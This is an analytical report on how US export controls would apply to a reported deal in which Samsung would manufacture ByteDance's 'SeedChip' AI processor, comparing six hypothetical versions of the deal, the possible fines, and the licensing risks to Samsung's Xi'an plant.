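On the earlier rough estimate, Samsung would earn between $21 million and $75 million from SeedChip's wafers. The maximum civil fine would be twice that amount, or $42 million to $150 million. If Samsung also supplied the packaging and HBM, both the transaction value and the maximum fine would be several times larger. The same formula may explain the $1 billion reported as a possible penalty for TSMC, whose wafers for Sophgo were worth an estimated $500 million.

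Companies often pay much less than the maximum. The closest precedent is probably Seagate, an American disk-drive maker, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to drives Seagate had made outside the United States. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion, and the fine was roughly a seventh of the maximum. Samsung could expect some leniency if it reported a mistake itself, but very little if it had ignored signs that a customer's figures were false.

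BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars other companies from supplying the offender with goods subject to the EAR. Samsung could not run its advanced factories for long without American spare parts and software. But American companies depend on Samsung's memory, which is already scarce, so a full denial order would hurt them almost immediately. BIS would be much more likely to suspend the order on condition of good behaviour, as it did with Seagate.

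South Korea itself could face consequences. In November, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. Its possible responses include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. An openly declared Samsung order would hardly count as evasion, but the warning gives the South Korean government a reason to discourage doubtful orders.

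### The factory in Xi'an

Samsung has more to lose at its own plant in Xi'an, in north-western China, which by most estimates makes more than a third of the company's NAND flash. The plant needs a steady supply of American machines and parts.

Samsung's "validated end-user" status covered these supplies until the Commerce Department withdrew it in 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS had extended the status in October 2023 to everything subject to the EAR that the plant needed to make NAND, except equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits.

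Samsung and SK Hynix now need yearly licences to install certain American tools in China. RYT9's *Samsung-SK Hynix เร่งอัปเกรดโรงงานในจีน มุ่งผลิตชิป NAND ขั้นสูง* (2026) adds that the US government said in 2025 that it did not intend to license technology upgrades. Both companies are upgrading their Chinese NAND plants anyway, and Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks* (2026) reports that they are increasing equipment spending there through 2027. They may be installing machines they already had permission for, buying from suppliers outside the United States, or buying early in case the next approval is narrower. The terms of Samsung's approval for 2027 do not appear to be public.

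Yearly approval lets the US government punish Samsung without proving a violation, which BIS would have to do to impose a fine. Officials can hurt the Xi'an plant just by delaying a licence or leaving some machines out of it. Samsung would therefore have to consider how US officials would see a deal with ByteDance, even if its lawyers were certain the deal was legal.

SK Hynix's experience suggests that the risk is real. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York State, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). SK Hynix wanted permission to bring more equipment into its plant in Dalian, partly to help fund the American project. The approvals stalled, and Solidigm gave up its option on the land, according to Ma's *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (2026), a report in the Chinese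 state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. Neither company had confirmed a final plan, so SK Hynix may have had other reasons to hesitate. Still, if a planned $45 billion investment could not secure equipment for one Chinese plant, Samsung would be unwise to risk Xi'an for less than $100 million in wafers.

### Should BIS license a chip like SeedChip?

The Trump administration argues that selling the H200 to China supports American leadership. Every H200 that a Chinese company buys earns money for Nvidia, keeps Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software and takes a possible sale from Huawei. Little of this applies to SeedChip. American suppliers of chipmaking tools and design software would earn something, but ByteDance wants its own processor partly to buy fewer from Nvidia.

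Mast criticised BIS for approving H200 sales to Alibaba and Tencent even though both are on the Pentagon's list, and said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. On this view, a licence for SeedChip would be worse than one for the H200, because ByteDance's engineers would also gain experience that they could later take to a Chinese foundry.

Other critics think the US government is too hard on its allies. Lee (2026) argued in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* for accommodating South Korean chipmakers, whose factories and investment the United States needs. Chinese analysts quoted by Ma said the controls cut off income that could have paid for factories in America. Both arguments are about equipment for memory plants, where they are reasonable, but they give BIS little reason to let Samsung make AI processors for a Chinese customer.

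The best argument for a licence is consistency. If ByteDance may buy 10,000 H200s, it is hard to see what military danger the United States would avoid by refusing a licence for 100,000 much slower SeedChips with the same total computing power. BIS could attach the same conditions on testing and military use to both. A refusal makes more sense as industrial policy, since it would protect Nvidia's sales and keep scarce foundry capacity for American customers. That is a legitimate aim, but BIS justifies its controls mainly on grounds of national security, which is a weak reason to block a slow SeedChip.

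### What could change

None of the changes under discussion would clearly help Samsung. In January 2026, Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block licences for advanced AI chips much as it can block arms sales. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it did, Samsung would need BIS to grant a licence and Congress not to block it.

BIS could by itself extend case-by-case review to shipments from allied countries, or drop the link to American sales for chips far below the H200's performance, but it has proposed neither. Samsung can ask for such changes in its comments on the November rule. To make them, BIS would have to loosen its policy for Chinese chip designers just after tightening it, while Congress is examining the licences BIS has already granted.

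## Which versions of the deal the rules would allow

Outsiders can apply the rules only to hypothetical versions of the deal because they don't have SeedChip's specifications. Results differ a lot across the six versions below. Unless stated otherwise, ByteDance designs the chip, Samsung makes and packages it in South Korea, and the finished processors go to a data centre in mainland China. "Now" means since 19 November 2026, when BIS closed the transistor-count routes to Chinese designers.

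| Hypothetical version | Foundry presumption | Performance limits | Controlled memory | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large 4 nm chip with HBM | Applies | Probably exceeded | No, if inside a finished processor | Needed, very unlikely |
| 2. Small 4 nm chip with ordinary memory | Avoidable in February, applies now | Not reached if TPP is below 1,600 | No | Not needed in February; needed now, uncertain |
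| 3. Chip on a 14 nm process | As in version 2 | Not reached if TPP is below 2,400 and the die is large | No, if inside a finished processor | As in version 2 |
| 4. Chip designed by Broadcom, Qualcomm or MediaTek | Does not apply | Depends on the design | No, if inside a finished processor | Not needed below the limits |
| 5. ByteDance's chip delivered outside China | As in China | As in China | As in China | No easier than in China |
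| 6. Memory alone | Does not apply | Do not apply | Only HBM | HBM: needed, very unlikely. Other memory: normally not needed |

### Hypothetical 1: a large 4 nm chip with HBM

Suppose SeedChip has a 600-square-millimetre die and four stacks of HBM3E, which is roughly what most outlets that covered the talks seem to have had in mind.

At an estimated 137 million transistors per square millimetre, the die would have an approximated transistor count of 82 billion. The limit was 30 billion, so Samsung could not have overcome the foundry presumption even in February.

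A die of this size stays outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 1,920 (600 × 3.2). If ByteDance matched the computing density of Nvidia's H100, the TPP would be about 11,700. To stay under the limit, ByteDance would have to give up roughly five-sixths of that, and Samsung would still need BIS's approval because of the transistor count.

The HBM would not cause a separate problem as long as Samsung shipped it inside the finished processor. But BIS would be very unlikely to grant a licence, because the chip would ship from South Korea and have no American customers. A deliberately slowed version might have a better chance, although BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, which was also deliberately slowed, in 2025.

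### Hypothetical 2: a small 4 nm chip with ordinary memory

In February, Samsung could have shipped a 4 nm chip without a licence if it was small enough. The transistor limit allows a die of up to about 219 square millimetres, and at that size the density limit keeps the TPP below 1,600, or just under 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

This result doesn't depend much on the estimated transistor density of Samsung's process. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is outside 3A090 only if its die is larger than 500 square millimetres. A die that large would stay under the transistor limit only if the process fit fewer than 60 million transistors in each square millimetre, less than half the estimate.

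At the H100's density, ByteDance would need only about 82 of the 219 square millimetres for arithmetic. It could order a smaller, cheaper die, or fill the remaining area with on-die memory so that the chip fetched data from outside less often.

With ordinary memory, this version would have passed every test in February. Samsung now needs either a ruling from BIS or a licence, and licence applications formally face a presumption of denial. BIS could still accept test results showing that the chip is below the limits, but it has no obvious reason to hurry. BIS wrote that the November change gives the government "critical oversight" over companies from certain countries that use advanced chipmaking elsewhere, and ByteDance fits that description well.

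Chips already en route when the rule took effect may have had 30 days to arrive, a grace period that Morrison Foerster says applied to qualifying shipments.

### How many H200s would that equal?

One chip just under the limit has about a tenth of the H200's TPP of 15,832:

| Number of small chips | Combined TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 million | about 10,000 |
| 350,000 | 560 million | about 35,000 |

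The table assumes that every chip reaches the maximum and that all work uses 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, the same TPP allows 400 trillion operations per second. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so it would not speed up in the same way. For 4-bit work, 100,000 small chips could therefore equal about 20,000 H200s.

The largest omission is memory bandwidth. A die of about 219 square millimetres has room along its edges for perhaps 192 connections to GDDR7. At 28 gigabits per second each, they would provide 672 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for an H200. But 100,000 of the small chips would have a combined bandwidth of 67 million gigabytes per second, more than the 48 million of 10,000 H200s.

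This bandwidth would be hard to use because it is spread over so many chips. A model with 100 gigabytes of weights fits on a single H200 but would need six of the small chips, which have 18 gigabytes of memory each. Together, the six could read 4,032 gigabytes per second, not far below the H200. But they would have to exchange results many times for every token, and waiting for those exchanges could cancel much of the benefit. ByteDance would also have to pay for ten times as many packages, and for the boards and network equipment to connect them.

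### Would such a limited chip be worth making?

Several companies have used slower inference chips than this. The figures come from the manufacturers' published speeds for 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first MTIA chip | 819 | 176 |
| Rebellions' ATOM | 1,024 | 256 |
| Nvidia T4 | 1,040 | 320 |
| Nvidia L2 | 1,544 | 300 |
| Hypothetical small SeedChip | just under 1,600 | about 670 |

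Samsung already makes an inference chip in this class, ATOM, on its 5 nm process. The L2 is an even closer comparison because Nvidia designed it for China after the October 2023 rule and kept it just below the same limit.

Meta built its MTIA chip to recommend posts and advertisements. ByteDance has an enormous amount of similar work on TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. It would find 100,000 small chips useful for this work, and could also use them to sort comments, write captions or run modest language models.

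Chips within the limit would be a poor choice for ByteDance's largest chatbot and video models. The limit would also leave little room for improvement. Meta's second MTIA chip performs 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 421 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of 2,832 and a density of 6.7. An equivalent ByteDance chip would be subject to the export controls.

Chinese suppliers offer much faster processors than the small SeedChip. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500 by outside estimates, as much as eight small SeedChips combined. ByteDance would probably make the small chip only if it were very cheap, or if the order also secured a supply of memory.

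Samsung would earn little from the chipmaking itself, hardly enough to justify months of correspondence with BIS. About 278 dies of this size fit on a wafer. If 70% of them worked and Samsung charged $15,000 per wafer, an order for 100,000 chips would bring in about $8 million and one for 350,000 about $27 million.

### Hypothetical 3: a chip on an older process

In February, ByteDance could have had a more powerful chip at 14 nm than at 4 nm. The 14 nm chip could have had a TPP just under 2,400 on a 750-square-millimetre die. On the same assumptions as before, 100,000 of these chips would equal about 15,000 H200s.

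Samsung could also have added HBM, as it did for Baidu's Kunlun. In theory, a chip of this type was the best ByteDance could have designed itself and received from Samsung without a licence.

Its main drawback is electricity use. Kunlun performs 260 trillion operations per second at 150 watts, or about 1.7 trillion per watt. Nvidia's L4, made on a much newer process, performs about 3.4 trillion per watt. ByteDance would have paid roughly twice as much for electricity to do the same computation.

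A 14 nm chip now faces the same obstacle as a small 4 nm one, which is the presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security created in January 2025. Samsung's older 28 nm process would avoid that presumption because its transistors are flat.

A 28 nm inference chip could be workable. Google made its first TPU at 28 nm in 2015 and used it widely for inference. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 736. If ByteDance ordered a similar chip, BIS would not presume it restricted, and its TPP would be well below the limits. Samsung should normally need no licence if the chip used ordinary memory.

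Chinese foundries can make 28 nm and 14 nm chips, so ByteDance would gain little from ordering them in South Korea unless Samsung offered memory in return.

### Hypothetical 4: a chip designed by Broadcom, Qualcomm or MediaTek

All three companies are approved designers, so Samsung could ignore the transistor count if one of them really designed the chip. This was also true in February.

The chip could then be much larger. A 4 nm die of slightly more than 750 square millimetres could have a TPP just under 2,400 and sit beside fast HBM in a finished processor. The processor would resemble Nvidia's H20 and need no licence under the general rules. It would be far better for language models than the small chip in version 2, mainly because of its memory.

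A still faster chip could use the notification exception for part b. With a die of 800 square millimetres, its TPP could reach about 4,700, nearly three times that of version 2. But about 2,550 such chips would reach the data-centre threshold that generally rules out the exception. Chips in part a would need a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

Using an approved designer would also make packaging easier. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies send restricted chips to private firms outside China for production work, such as packaging in Malaysia. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the exception so that part a chips qualify only if they come from approved or authorised designers. Morrison Foerster report that the exception survived the November rule, so a Qualcomm design could apparently still use it, but ByteDance's own design could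 not.

It is unclear how much of the design work the approved company has to do. Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, attributed help with securing foundry capacity to Qualcomm. That help would not be enough, since reserving production lines is a commercial service.

The same problem could affect the CPU that ByteDance is developing. The foundry presumption covers logic chips in general, so a ByteDance CPU designed for a modern process would also need BIS's approval, even though AI arithmetic wouldn't be its main use.

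Bloomberg's view in May was that manufacturers faced no regulatory risk from chips below the performance limits. That still looks right if Qualcomm designs the chip, but it is now wrong if ByteDance does.

### Hypothetical 5: delivery to a ByteDance data centre outside China

If Samsung sent the chips to Finland, the same foundry presumption, performance limits and treatment of memory inside a finished processor would apply.

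If the chip fell under part a, in fact or by presumption, Samsung would still need a licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses. The more lenient review in the new data-centre rule would probably not help, because BIS's January policy prevails when an application falls under more than one review policy.

ByteDance might have a slightly better chance with a part b chip from an approved designer. Under section 744.23, BIS reviews some licence applications case by case when a foreign product that isn't subject to the licence requirement does the same job. ByteDance could point to Chinese processors already on the market, although BIS might answer that they are not equivalent.

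Buying finished servers from a company in another country would not change much either. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre control applies to foreign-made machines however little controlled content they contain, so restricted chips remain covered after a manufacturer builds them into a server.

ByteDance would therefore have only practical reasons to take delivery abroad. It might need computing power near its European users, for example, or want to avoid China's import restrictions. In Thailand, it would face an additional US licence requirement.

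### Hypothetical 6: memory alone

Samsung could sell ByteDance memory without making a processor for it. The foundry presumption covers only logic chips, and the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density don't apply to memory, so whether the rules would allow the sale depends on the type of memory.

Modern HBM needs a licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses, so CSIS describes the control as a prohibition in practice. The exception for slow, older HBM leaves ByteDance little flexibility. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* would bar Samsung from selling through a distributor and require any company handling the stacks in transit to be a freight or customs agent hired by the packaging site.

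Samsung would normally need no licence to sell ByteDance DDR5, LPDDR, GDDR7 or flash, either in February or now. ByteDance could put these chips in servers with Nvidia processors, or attach them to an accelerator made by a Chinese foundry. If ByteDance wanted the deal mainly for the memory, a contract for these products might have given it much of what it wanted.

It would be harder to negotiate without a foundry order, however, because Samsung can sell all its memory to other customers.

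### Samsung's shipments since the November rule

The Financial Times reported on 19 November that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they would pause some shipments until the US government granted licences. It named Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, and ByteDance as Samsung customers, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). This seems to be the strongest published sign that Samsung has made chips for ByteDance. The pause did not cover all of these customers' chips, and its scale is unconfirmed.

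박 does not mention SeedChip, and Samsung could have been making a networking or video chip for ByteDance. 박 does report that some Chinese companies had avoided licences by having independent packaging and testing firms confirm that their chips were not restricted. If Samsung was supplying an AI chip to ByteDance this way, the package must have contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, as in versions 2 and 3. A large 4 nm chip with HBM could not have qualified. Version 4 fits the report less well, because a pause would be surprising if an approved designer had vouched for the chip.

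No lawyer or analyst appears to have published an assessment of the reported ByteDance deal. Lawyers and analysts have commented more generally on the November rule, and they disagree mainly about how much it will hurt Chinese companies. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reported that several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains. It predicted that the rule would hurt AI model developers and help Chinese chip designers, foundries and equipment makers. ByteDance is mainly a model developer, and its chip team depends on foreign foundries, so the rule would probably hurt it.

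Industry insiders cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) thought that the rule could disrupt supplies in the short term, but that the damage would depend on how strictly the US government enforced it and whether Chinese manufacturers had enough capacity.

Licensing could also soften the effect. An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably approve chips for consumer smartphones, though the delays could seriously disrupt production. ByteDance can't count on similar treatment for a data-centre processor, even a slow one, because BIS is trying to limit AI computing in China. With the small chip in version 2, BIS would have to decide whether to use its new powers to stop a product that its own performance limits allow.
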